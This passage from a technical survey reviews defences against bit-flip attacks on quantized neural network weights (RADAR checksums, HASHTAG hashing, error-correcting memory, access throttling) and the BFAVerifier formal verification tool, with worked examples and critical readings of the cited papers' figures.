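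*Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) tested both methods against the same gradient-guided search. With the defence, the search needed 19.3 times as many flips to push ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 below 11 per cent, and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11. If the undefended ResNet-20 fails after about ten flips, as in the earlier trials, the defended one fails after roughly 200. These methods need no extra check while the network runs, but they can reduce its accuracy, often severely according to *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021).

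### A checksum that catches one flip and misses two

A detector checks whether the weights have changed, without modifying them. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, began by studying which bits the gradient-guided search chooses. In 100 attacks of ten flips each, all the flips in ResNet-20 and 91 per cent of those in ResNet-18 hit sign bits. *RADAR* therefore uses a very short checksum aimed at sign bits.

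RADAR divides the weights of a layer into groups and adds up the stored integers in each group. From the sum M it keeps two bits:

S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2, S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod 2 gives 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. The correct values stay in memory on the processor chip, which Li and colleagues assume the attacker cannot alter. Each time the weights arrive from main memory, RADAR computes the two bits again and compares them.

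Flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit weight changes M by 128, so a single sign flip always changes S_B. Two sign flips in the same direction change M by 256, which leaves S_B unchanged but changes S_A. If one sign bit goes from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0, M stays the same, so neither S_A nor S_B changes.

The four output weights of the small four-bit network can form one group. The sign bit of a four-bit weight is worth 8 instead of 128, so the divisors become 16 and 8. The stored integers below are in the order h₁ to y₁, h₂ to y₁, h₁ to y₂, h₂ to y₂.

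| Fault | Stored integers | M | S_A, S_B | Prediction on (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7, 0, 6, −1 | −2 | 1, 1 | Class 1 |
| Sign flip in h₂ to y₂ | −7, 0, 6, 7 | 6 | 0, 0 | Class 2 |
| Sign flips in h₂ to y₁ and h₂ to y₂ | −7, −8, 6, 7 | −2 | 1, 1 | Class 2 |
| Sign flip in h₁ to y₂ | −7, 0, −2, −1 | −10 | 1, 0 | Class 1 |

The checksum catches the harmful flip in the second row. In the third row, a second flip hides the first from the checksum and worsens the error, raising class 2's winning margin from 1 to 15/7. In the last row, the checksum raises an alarm for a flip that is harmless on this input because h₁ is 0.

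RADAR makes such cancellation harder to arrange. A secret key determines which weights are added and which are subtracted, and the weights in each group come from scattered positions in the layer. If RADAR subtracts the weight from h₂ to y₁, the two flips in the third row raise the sum from −2 to 14, which changes S_A. But with random signs, any two sign flips in one group still cancel half the time, whatever their directions. The protection therefore also depends on the attacker not knowing which weights share a group.

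On ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 of the ten flips in each attack. It needed 5.6 kilobytes of protected memory and increased the running time by 1.8 per cent. The abstract's figure of less than 1 per cent excludes the time taken to scatter the groups.

Li and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about the checksum but not its secrets, and who adds ten more flips to cancel the first ten. On ResNet-20, detection dropped sharply when each group consisted of neighbouring weights, but stayed near its earlier level when each group's weights were scattered. An attacker can also try to get round the checksum by avoiding sign bits. Flipping the next bit down changes M by 64, so M crosses a multiple of 128 only about half the time. However, the attacker then needs around 30 flips instead of ten to do similar damage, and a third checksum bit detects these flips too. The checksum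 doesn't cover biases, and flips in them can also change a prediction, as they did in the small network.

### A hash that always notices one changed weight

HASHTAG replaces the sum with a hash, a short value that depends on every weight in a layer and on their order. It starts from a fixed byte and processes the 8-bit weights x₁, x₂ and so on one at a time:

h_n = T(h_(n−1) XOR x_n)

XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. T is a table that lists each of the 256 possible bytes once, in shuffled order.

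Both operations are reversible, so two different running values remain different as long as the weights that follow are the same. Changing exactly one weight in the layer therefore always changes the final hash, no matter which of the weight's bits flipped. This guarantee is stronger than RADAR's, which holds for sign bits. If two or more weights change, the last changed weight can cancel the effect of the earlier changes, but only one of its 256 possible values does so. Javaheripi and Koushanfar therefore put the chance of a miss at 1/256, provided the attacker doesn't know the order in which the hash reads the weights.

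For an attack that changes several weights in each of l layers, the HASHTAG paper gives (1/256)^l as a lower bound on the detection rate. This is evidently a slip, since (1/256)^l is the probability of missing the attack. The formula also assumes that HASHTAG hashes all l layers. By default, to save time, it hashes only the layers that a gradient calculation ranks as most sensitive, and it cannot detect changes in the others.

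Hashing between one and five layers was enough to detect all 50 runs of the standard attack on each of six networks. For ResNet-18, hashing two of the 21 layers was enough. Checking those two took 0.7 milliseconds, while one prediction took about 200 milliseconds on the same device. Each hashed layer needs 257 bytes of storage. The check raised no false alarms, because an unchanged layer always gives the same hash.

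Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker knows which layers are hashed, but they measured the 100 per cent detection rate against an attack that does not use this knowledge to avoid them. An attacker who did could limit the search to the other 19 layers of ResNet-18, and the experiments do not show how many flips that would take. Hashing every layer would remove that option and need only about 5.4 kilobytes of storage, though the checks would take longer.

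### What to do after an alarm

The safest response to an alarm is to reload the weights from a clean copy, as HASHTAG recommends. This restores exactly the network that the owner tested or verified, but predictions must stop during the reload. RADAR avoids the interruption by setting every weight in the affected group to zero. Most weights are small, so zero is usually closer to the original weight than a value with a flipped sign bit.

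Ten flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 per cent to 0.18 per cent. Zeroing restored it to 66.3 per cent with groups of 128 weights and 60.7 per cent with groups of 512. RADAR's abstract states that accuracy recovers to above 69 per cent, but the paper's table of results does not support that figure.

Zeroing a group of weights creates an unverified network, because a proof for the original weights no longer applies. Li and colleagues measured only accuracy. In the small network, zeroing the output group would make both scores 0 on every input, so even a correct alarm would produce a tie. Larger networks lose less from one zeroed group. One could verify the zeroed networks in advance. With groups of 512 weights, ResNet-18 has about 23,000 possible networks with one zeroed group, compared with 93 million with one flipped bit.

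Another method, weight reconstruction, adjusts the weights locally during every prediction to reduce the effect of flipped bits. According to Javaheripi and Koushanfar, it increases the number of flips an attacker needs but makes the network less accurate, and it cannot detect attacks.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with each block of data, called a word. The usual code corrects any single flip in a word and detects any two. If three or more bits flip, it may change the word to another wrong value without warning. The guarantee for one or two flips is a theorem about the code, so it holds regardless of what caused the flips or what the data represent.

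Error correction would have fixed every flip in the 2025 GPUHammer experiments, because each was alone in its row of memory, and NVIDIA recommended it as the main defence. However, Lin and colleagues found in those experiments that switching it on slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10 per cent, and it also takes up about 6 per cent of the memory. *GPUBreach* (2026), which describes a later attack that also assumes error correction is off, notes that some users leave it off to avoid the slowdown and loss of memory.

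In the GPUThor experiments, Lin and colleagues recorded roughly 189,000 flips with error correction off, in 16 memory banks across four GPU models. Counting 16 bytes as a word, they found 387 words with two flips and two words with three. More than 99 per cent of the flips were alone in their word, so a working error-correcting code would have corrected them. With error correction on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one shut the GPU down until a reset. Triple flips led to wrong corrections, and after a double flip, programs could go on using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the shutdown. The researchers used these weaknesses in the error correction to take control of the computer.

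The layout of the code is uncertain. From earlier analyses, Lin and colleagues infer one check byte for every 16 bytes of data, but eight check bits are too few for the usual guarantee of correcting any single flip and detecting any double flip. Eight bits provide 255 distinct error signals, and the guarantee requires at least 271. A word has 136 bits including the check bits, so single flips need 136 signals. The 135 double flips that include the first bit need another 135, different from each other and from the single-flip signals. Either the real layout is different, for example a two-byte code over 32 bytes, or the GPU treats some double flips as single ones.

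TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l'attacco che aggira l'ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* reports that a notice NVIDIA published on 21 August 2026 still recommends error correction, now together with an isolation measure. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported in early September that no patch was being rolled out.

### Throttling memory accesses

Rowhammer flips bits by accessing a row many times before the memory refreshes the neighbouring rows. Throttling delays repeated accesses to keep their number below the level at which bits flip. If the limit is low enough for every cell, Rowhammer cannot change any bit, and a proof for the stored weights remains valid.

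It is hard to know how low the limit must be. The lowest count that caused a flip in the GPUHammer experiments was about 12,300 accesses, but this comes from eight weak cells on one card, and other cells may be weaker. In memory for ordinary processors, the lowest count fell from 139,000 in an older generation to 4,800 in a newer low-power type, so a limit that is safe for one chip may be too high for the next. Lin and colleagues mention delaying accesses as a defence that might carry over from ordinary processors to GPUs, but they did not test it or measure its overhead. Throttling also does not prevent flips caused by radiation.

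### From intact memory to a safe prediction

An error-correcting code restores the stored network even if that network misclassifies its inputs. A hash detects that a weight has changed, whether or not the change is harmful, and neither method involves the margin.

Tests of binarization and clustering do concern predictions, but they give an upper bound on the smallest number of harmful flips, whereas a guarantee needs a lower bound, such as a certified radius. If an attack succeeds with 200 flips, the smallest harmful number is at most 200. When a defence makes an attack need more flips, the network may have become more robust, or the attack's search may have become worse at finding harmful flips.

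A search can miss harmful flips, as in the small network. On (1, 1), the neuron h₁ is inactive, so small changes to its incoming weights have no effect and the gradients for those weights are zero. Flipping the sign bit of either weight alone leaves the neuron inactive. Flipping both activates it, and the network outputs class 2, as in the earlier box example. For a search that follows the gradient and flips one bit at a time, nothing favours either bit, so its failure to find this pair would not show that the pair is harmless.

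Combining a guarantee about memory with a proof for fixed weights gives a guarantee about predictions. Suppose each four-bit parameter of the small network is stored with three check bits in a Hamming code, which corrects any single flip among the seven bits. With at most one flip per parameter, each of the 12 parameters has eight possible states, which gives 8¹², or about 69 billion, fault patterns. The code corrects all of them, so DeepPoly's single proof for inputs between 0.8 and 1.2, which covers no flips on its own, holds for every pattern.

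The combined guarantee no longer holds when two flips hit the same parameter, because this Hamming code then always restores a wrong value. The check bits increase the memory for parameters by 75 per cent. Protecting only some parameters would use less memory, but the owner would first have to prove that flips in the others are harmless. A verifier such as BFAVerifier could help the owner choose which parameters to protect.

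## BFAVerifier: proofs against flips in a single parameter

To leave some parameters unprotected, an engineer needs a proof that flips in them are harmless. Zhang and colleagues' tool, BFAVerifier, first tries to prove this one parameter at a time. It replaces the parameter with intervals that contain every value the flips can give it, then bounds the margin with SymPoly, an extension of DeepPoly. If some parameters remain unproven, it encodes all of those in one mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Zhang and colleagues published the method in April 2025 in the *Proceedings of the ACM on Programming Languages*. The results below come from their February 2025 preprint.

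### What the attacker may change

An (m, n)-attack vector specifies up to m parameters and up to n bits to flip in each. In the small four-bit network, one (2, 2)-attack vector flips the second and fourth bits of the weight from x₁ to h₁ and the third bit of the weight from x₂ to h₁, counting from the right. This changes the first weight from 1001 (−0.7) to 0011 (0.3) and the second from 1101 (−0.3) to 1001 (−0.7).

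Zhang and colleagues call a network tolerant to bit-flip attacks (BFA-tolerant) on an input region X if no permitted attack vector changes its prediction anywhere in X. The definition also works for other conditions on the output, such as fairness or the absence of a backdoor. BFAVerifier handles m = 1, and the experiments set n to 1, 2 or 4.

### The values a parameter can reach

For each parameter, BFAVerifier computes two intervals, one for the non-negative values that up to n flips can produce and one for the negative values. Changing the most significant 1s below the sign bit to 0 gives the lower end of each interval, and changing the most significant 0s below the sign bit to 1 gives the upper end.

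A parameter stored as 85 is 01010101 in eight bits. Flipping one bit below the sign bit can lower it as far as 21 or raise it as far as 117, and these are the bounds of the non-negative interval. Flipping the sign bit gives −43, the only negative value. With up to two flips, the non-negative interval is 5 to 125 and the negative interval is −107 to −11.

When n = 1, one of the two intervals is always a single value, because only the sign bit can change the sign. The other interval contains many values that no flip can produce. For an original value of 85, this interval runs from 21 to 117, and only eight of its 97 integers are reachable, including 85 itself.

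### An interval weight times a ReLU

DeepPoly's back-substitution fails when a coefficient may be positive or negative. SymPoly avoids this by introducing a new variable t for the product of the uncertain weight w and the hidden value h. The next sum contains t with a coefficient of 1, so back-substitution works as usual once t has linear bounds.

Suppose w lies between w_L and w_U, and DeepPoly has already found bounds A ≤ h ≤ B, where A and B are linear in the neuron's sum z. SymPoly uses these bounds for t:

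| Interval of w | Lower bound on t | Upper bound on t |
|---|---|---|
| w_L ≥ 0 | w_L·A | w_U·B |
| w_U ≤ 0 | w_L·B | w_U·A |
| w_L < 0 < w_U | w_L·B | w_U·B |

The rules rely on ReLU outputs being non-negative. If w_L ≥ 0, for example, then w·h ≥ w_L·h because h is not negative, and w_L·h ≥ w_L·A because A is a lower bound on h.

These bounds preserve the product's dependence on the inputs, which DeepPoly's rule for interval coefficients discards. In the earlier example, two hidden values a and b both equal an input x between 1 and 2, and the margin is a + c·b with c between −0.5 and 0.5. DeepPoly's rule gives a lower bound of 0. SymPoly replaces c·b with its lower bound −0.5·x, so the margin is at least 0.5·x. Since x is at least 1, SymPoly's lower bound is 0.5, which is the true minimum.

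Now let z lie between −1 and 2. DeepPoly's bounds on h are A = z and B = (2/3)·(z + 1), and SymPoly's bounds on the product are as follows.

| Interval of w | Lower bound | Upper bound | Numeric range | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5·z | (2/3)·(z + 1) | −0.5 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 1 | −(2/3)·(z + 1) | (2/3)·(z + 1) | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |

When w is between 0.5 and 1, the bounds are exact at z = 2, where the product ranges from 1 to 2, but loose at z = 0, where they allow values up to 2/3 although the product is 0. When w is between −1 and 1, they allow values from −2/3 to 2/3 at z = 0.

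Zhang and colleagues bound the weight and the ReLU together because bounding them in two steps would lose precision. After the first step, DeepPoly's lower bound on h is −1, so the second step would have to allow for −1 times the largest weight, 1. For w between 0.5 and 1, the best linear lower bound would then be (2/3)·z − 1/3, which falls to −1 instead of −0.5. The area between the bounds would be 3 instead of 2.25. According to Zhang and colleagues, no other fixed pair of linear bounds per neuron is tighter than SymPoly's.

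Weights in the first layer multiply inputs instead of hidden values. If an input x cannot be negative, the product lies between w_L·x and w_U·x, and SymPoly uses these bounds. If x can have either sign, SymPoly bounds the product with straight lines that join the four corners of the region that x and w span. The preprint's appendix swaps the slopes of the upper and lower lines, but the main text gives them correctly. An uncertain bias only shifts the sum, so SymPoly adds the lowest bias to the lower bound and the highest to the upper bound without losing precision.

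### Splitting the interval

BFAVerifier analyses the negative and non-negative intervals in separate runs. For the neuron above, splitting the interval from −1 to 1 at zero gives these bounds:

| Interval of w | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −(2/3)·(z + 1) | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | (2/3)·(z + 1) |

The two halves together cover the same area as the unsplit interval, so the split doesn't help at this neuron, but it does help in the next layer. If the product t is the whole input to another ReLU, that ReLU is unstable when t ranges from −2 to 2. After the split, t is never positive in one run and never negative in the other, so the second ReLU needs no relaxation in either run.

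The split immediately tightens the bounds for a first-layer weight with a signed input. If the input x and the weight w both range from −1 to 1, the bounds on their product without the split are −1 and 1 for every x. With the split, the bounds at x = 0 are −1/2 and 1/2, where the true product is 0.

If SymPoly cannot prove an interval safe, BFAVerifier halves it, shrinks each half to the smallest interval containing all its reachable values, and tries again. For the stored value 85, the interval from 21 to 117 splits into 21 to 69 and 81 to 117, which excludes the unreachable values from 70 to 80. The interval from 81 to 117 then splits into 81 to 93 and the single value 117.

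At worst, the search reaches single values, and SymPoly then does the same calculation as DeepPoly on one altered network. The search stops as soon as one of these values remains unproved, because that is enough to send the parameter to the next stage.

### The small network, parameter by parameter

With both inputs between 0.8 and 1.2, enumeration with DeepPoly proved 40 of the small network's 48 single flips harmless. BFAVerifier sorts by parameter instead. Working through its rules by hand proves six of the 12 parameters safe, five weights and one bias:

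| Parameter | Intervals after one flip | Why every flip is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to h₁ | −0.8 to −0.3, and 0.1 | h₁ stays at 0 |
| x₂ to h₁ | −0.7 to −0.1, and 0.5 | The margin is at least 0.071 |
| x₂ to h₂ | −0.1, and 0.3 to 0.7 | h₂ stays positive and h₁ stays at 0 |
| h₁ to y₁ and h₁ to y₂ | Any | Both weights multiply 0 |
| Bias of h₁ | −0.8, and 0 to 0.4 | h₁ stays at 0 |

Two runs per parameter are enough here, so 12 runs cover 24 flips. The other six parameters each have at least one flip that changes the prediction or produces a tie somewhere in the region, so they go to the mixed-integer stage.

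### Selecting one altered value

Let w be an unproved parameter and w¹, w², … the values that flips can give it. The program replaces w with

w + (w¹ − w)·δ₁ + (w² − w)·δ₂ + …,

where each δ is 0 or 1. One further constraint makes the δ variables of all the unproved parameters add up to exactly 1, so the solver must choose one parameter and one altered value for it. For the weight from h₂ to y₂ in the small network, the expression is

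−1/7 + (8/7)·δ₁ − (4/7)·δ₂ − (2/7)·δ₃ − (1/7)·δ₄,

and setting δ₁ = 1 gives the sign flip to 1.

The rest of the program is Lomuscio and Maganti's encoding of the network, plus a constraint that the network outputs some other class. The products of δ variables and activations are linearized in the way described for bit variables. If the program has no solution, the network is BFA-tolerant. Otherwise, a solution gives the parameter, its altered value and an input that the altered network misclassifies, which anyone can check by running the altered network on that input.

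The program needs one δ for every altered value. An 8-bit parameter has eight possible altered values if one bit flips and 162 if up to four do, so it matters a great deal that the reachability analysis leaves few parameters unproved.

BFAVerifier treats a tie as a failure only if the tied class comes before the correct one in the list of classes. In the small network, class 1 is correct and comes first, so ties don't count as failures. Flips in the weight from x₁ to h₂ or in the bias of h₂ can produce ties but never a win for class 2, so BFAVerifier would find no fault in either parameter alone. It would still find the harmful flips in the other four parameters.

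### Why it is faster than enumeration

Zhang and colleagues first compared SymPoly with the naive method on 28 classifiers of handwritten digits, which had three or five hidden layers of 10 to 1,024 neurons and 4-bit or 8-bit parameters. They picked 20 images per network and allowed each pixel to change by 0, 2 or 4, presumably in grey levels. All the resulting input regions were robust before any flip. They tested each region with three limits on the number of flipped bits, which made 5,040 tasks in total. The table gives the total computing time in GPU hours.

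| Bits per parameter | Naive method | SymPoly with binary search | SymPoly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 72.9 | 14.2 | 13.6 |
| 8 | 488.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 |

Zhang and colleagues report that one SymPoly run takes about as long as one DeepPoly run, so the number of runs explains SymPoly's speedup over the naive method. For an 8-bit parameter, the naive method makes 8 runs for single flips, 36 for up to two flips and 162 for up to four, or 206 in total. SymPoly usually needs two runs in each case, or six in total. The ratio is about 34, close to the measured speedup of 33. At 4 bits, the totals are 29 and 6, and their ratio is also close to the measured speedup of about 5.

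By the same count, the speedup is only about fourfold when the attacker may flip one bit of an 8-bit parameter. Most of the thirtyfold speedup comes from cases where the attacker may flip up to four bits of the same parameter.

Using intervals barely reduces precision. The share of parameters that the naive method proved safe but SymPoly with binary search did not was 0.00 per cent, to two decimal places, in every setting. Without binary search, it was up to 0.59 per cent. SymPoly also proved a few parameters safe that the naive method could not, up to 0.11 per cent on average. This is possible because DeepPoly chooses each unstable neuron's lower bound by area. A wider interval can change that choice, and the new bound sometimes works better in the rest of the proof.

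In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues checked only a sample of 100 weights and up to 100 biases from each layer, or about one parameter in 5,000 in the largest network. Small layers are heavily overrepresented in such a sample, so the shares of sampled parameters found to be safe, between about 95 and 99 per cent, do not describe whole networks.

### Collision avoidance: mostly counterexamples

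In the next experiments, an attack could target any weight or bias. One set of tasks used 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 8-bit parameters. DeepPoly could prove few of the standard safety properties on the original networks, so Zhang and colleagues used retrained versions. They kept the 55 network-property pairs that DeepPoly could prove without flips and tested each for up to one, two and four flips, with a time limit of one hour.

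| Situation and required advice | Parameters proved safe | Proved | Falsified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder ahead: weak left | 99.8% | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Intruder ahead: weak right | 99.9% | 1 | 26 | 0 |
| Intruder ahead: strong left | 99.9% | 0 | 23 | 1 |
| Intruder ahead: strong right | 99.7% | 0 | 27 | 0 |
| Intruder near, from the left: strong right | 98.0% | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Intruder far away: clear of conflict | 99.5% | 13 | 13 | 16 |

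BFAVerifier decided 147 of the 165 tasks, with 133 counterexamples and 14 proofs. Zhang and colleagues count both as "solved", so a high number of solved tasks does not mean that the networks are safe. In the first and fourth rows, BFAVerifier found a counterexample for every task, including those with a single flip. Flipping one bit is therefore enough to break any of the 17 pairs in those rows, even though each had a valid proof for its original weights.

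A network is safe only if all its parameters are, so a high percentage in the second column does not prove a network safe. These networks have about 13,300 parameters. Even when 99.9 per cent are proved safe, about 13 remain unproved, and the network is unsafe if a flip in any one of them is harmful.

Binary search helped here as well. Without it, 25 tasks timed out instead of 18, because the mixed-integer program received more parameters.

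### Digit classifiers

On the six small digit architectures, BFAVerifier decided all 2,160 tasks. Zhang and colleagues say they verified the absence of attacks in all of them, but the detailed results again include many counterexamples. The following results are for 8-bit parameters, one flip and unchanged pixels, with 20 images per network.

| Hidden layers | Parameters proved safe | Proved | Falsified |
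|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 99.7% | 0 | 20 |
| 3 × 30 | 99.9% | 11 | 9 |
| 3 × 50 | 99.9% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 10 | 99.2% | 0 | 20 |
| 5 × 30 | 99.9% | 20 | 0 |
| 5 × 50 | 99.9% | 0 | 20 |

BFAVerifier proved 51 of the 120 tasks and falsified the other 69. SymPoly on its own proved 47 and left 73 open, but 69 of those had a real fault and so could not have been proved.

When the pixels don't change, however, X contains only one input, so running every altered network once on that input would give the same answers. The largest of these networks has about 50,000 parameters, which means about 400,000 possible single-bit flips. The table is therefore better evidence of SymPoly's precision than of a need for a verifier on these tasks.

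This need is clearer when the input pixels may change. Zhang and colleagues verified all the parameters of two larger ReLU classifiers, one with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each and the other with five. The next table combines their results for both networks, both bit-widths and all three limits on flips.

| Largest pixel change | Proved | Falsified | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 239 | 1 | 0 |
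| 2 | 232 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 141 | 11 | 88 |

SymPoly produced 592 of the 612 proofs. The mixed-integer program was run on the 128 tasks that SymPoly left unproved. It proved 20, falsified 20 and ran out of time on 88. Extending the time limit to four hours settled some of those 88, with more proofs than counterexamples.

The preprint's summary table lists all 360 tasks for the network with three hidden layers as solved, but 34 of them timed out, so the correct number is 326. For the other network, the table correctly excludes timeouts and gives 306.

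Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger networks tolerate flips better. Their results mostly fit this, but the 5 × 50 network failed on every image while the smaller 5 × 30 network passed on every one. According to the preprint's captions, the small networks came from quantization-aware training and the large ones from rounding after training, so size may not be the only cause.

Network size is a harder limit. With pixel changes allowed, SymPoly took about 34 minutes for one input region on these two networks. Their layer sizes imply about 100,000 and 120,000 parameters (the preprint lists 10,000 more for each, apparently because it counts one weight matrix too many). The next larger network has roughly a million, so two runs per parameter would take about five hours even if each run were no slower. Zhang and colleagues announce tests on the networks with 512 and 1,024 neurons per layer,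 but report no complete verification of any of them.

### A list of parameters to protect

When BFAVerifier cannot prove a whole network safe, it still lists the parameters it could not prove safe individually. Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only these, perhaps 0.01 per cent of the network, with a method such as a hash or an error-correcting code. The list contains every vulnerable parameter and possibly some harmless ones, because the mixed-integer program stops at the first fault and does not check each parameter separately. An attacker could also use the tool to find bits worth flipping.

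The list is valid for one input region. To protect predictions on many images, the owner would have to combine the lists for all their regions, and inputs outside those regions would still have no guarantee. The list also covers only changes to a single parameter. In the small network, the weights from x₁ to h₁ and from x₂ to h₁ are each safe on their own, but flipping both sign bits makes the network predict class 2 on (1, 1).

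Other methods select weights by estimated damage. *SANAI* (2026) describes an error-correcting scheme that stores its check bits inside the weights. In a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 photographs, the harm was concentrated in the top 1 per cent of weights, as ranked by a damage score. Protecting the layers that contain these weights, about a quarter of the model, preserved a reported 95.0 per cent, apparently the accuracy, at a bit error rate of 6 per cent. The network is far larger, and the flips far more numerous, than BFAVerifier can handle, but a low damage score does not prove that a weight is harmless.

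Zhang and colleagues also found that the share of unproved parameters was highest in the early layers of the collision-avoidance networks and in the middle layers of the small digit classifiers, and they suggest protecting those layers first. But an unproved parameter is not necessarily vulnerable. Bounds loosen as they pass through more layers, which may partly explain the high share in the early layers of the collision-avoidance networks.

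### What BFAVerifier leaves open

BFAVerifier's most important limit is that its proofs do not cover attackers who can change more than one parameter. The one-parameter case still matters in practice, because *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) shows that a single flip can plant a backdoor in a quantized network. SymPoly's rules also work with several uncertain parameters, so in principle BFAVerifier could check every pair. A network with 100,000 parameters has about 5 billion pairs, and each pair needs four runs to cover both signs of both parameters. At a hundredth of a second per run, checking every pair would take more than six years for one input region. Zhang and colleagues leave open how to group pairs so that one run covers many of them.

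For convolutional networks, Zhang and colleagues propose writing each convolutional layer as an ordinary layer in which several connections carry copies of the same weight. SymPoly then relaxes each copy's product separately, and they expect this to cause a significant loss of precision. They report no experiments on such networks.

A mixed-integer program can only approximate smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh with straight pieces. For these functions, BFAVerifier has only the SymPoly stage, with rules for weight intervals that do not cross zero, so it is sound but not complete. On classifiers with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, it proved 347 of 360 tasks with sigmoid and 311 with tanh, and left the rest undecided.

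BFAVerifier has not been tested on networks with floating-point weights. The method would need only different intervals, but a flipped exponent bit makes those intervals enormous. Zhang and colleagues argue that these networks are almost always vulnerable, so looking for attacks is more useful than looking for proofs.

The BFAVerifier paper names two ways to tighten the bounds for quantized networks: splitting unstable neurons into cases, as branch-and-bound verifiers do, and optimising the slopes of the lower bounds instead of fixing them in advance. Both would reduce the number of "unknown" answers, but the verifier would still have to check the same number of parameters.

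Later research has taken other approaches to parameter changes. Evans and Tanner study small changes, and *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) studies bit flips in networks built from logic operations and lookup tables, where SymPoly's rules for weighted sums would not apply directly. Wurm overlooks BFA-tolerance, which Zhang and colleagues had defined the year before, in saying that the verification literature defines robustness only for changes to the input.
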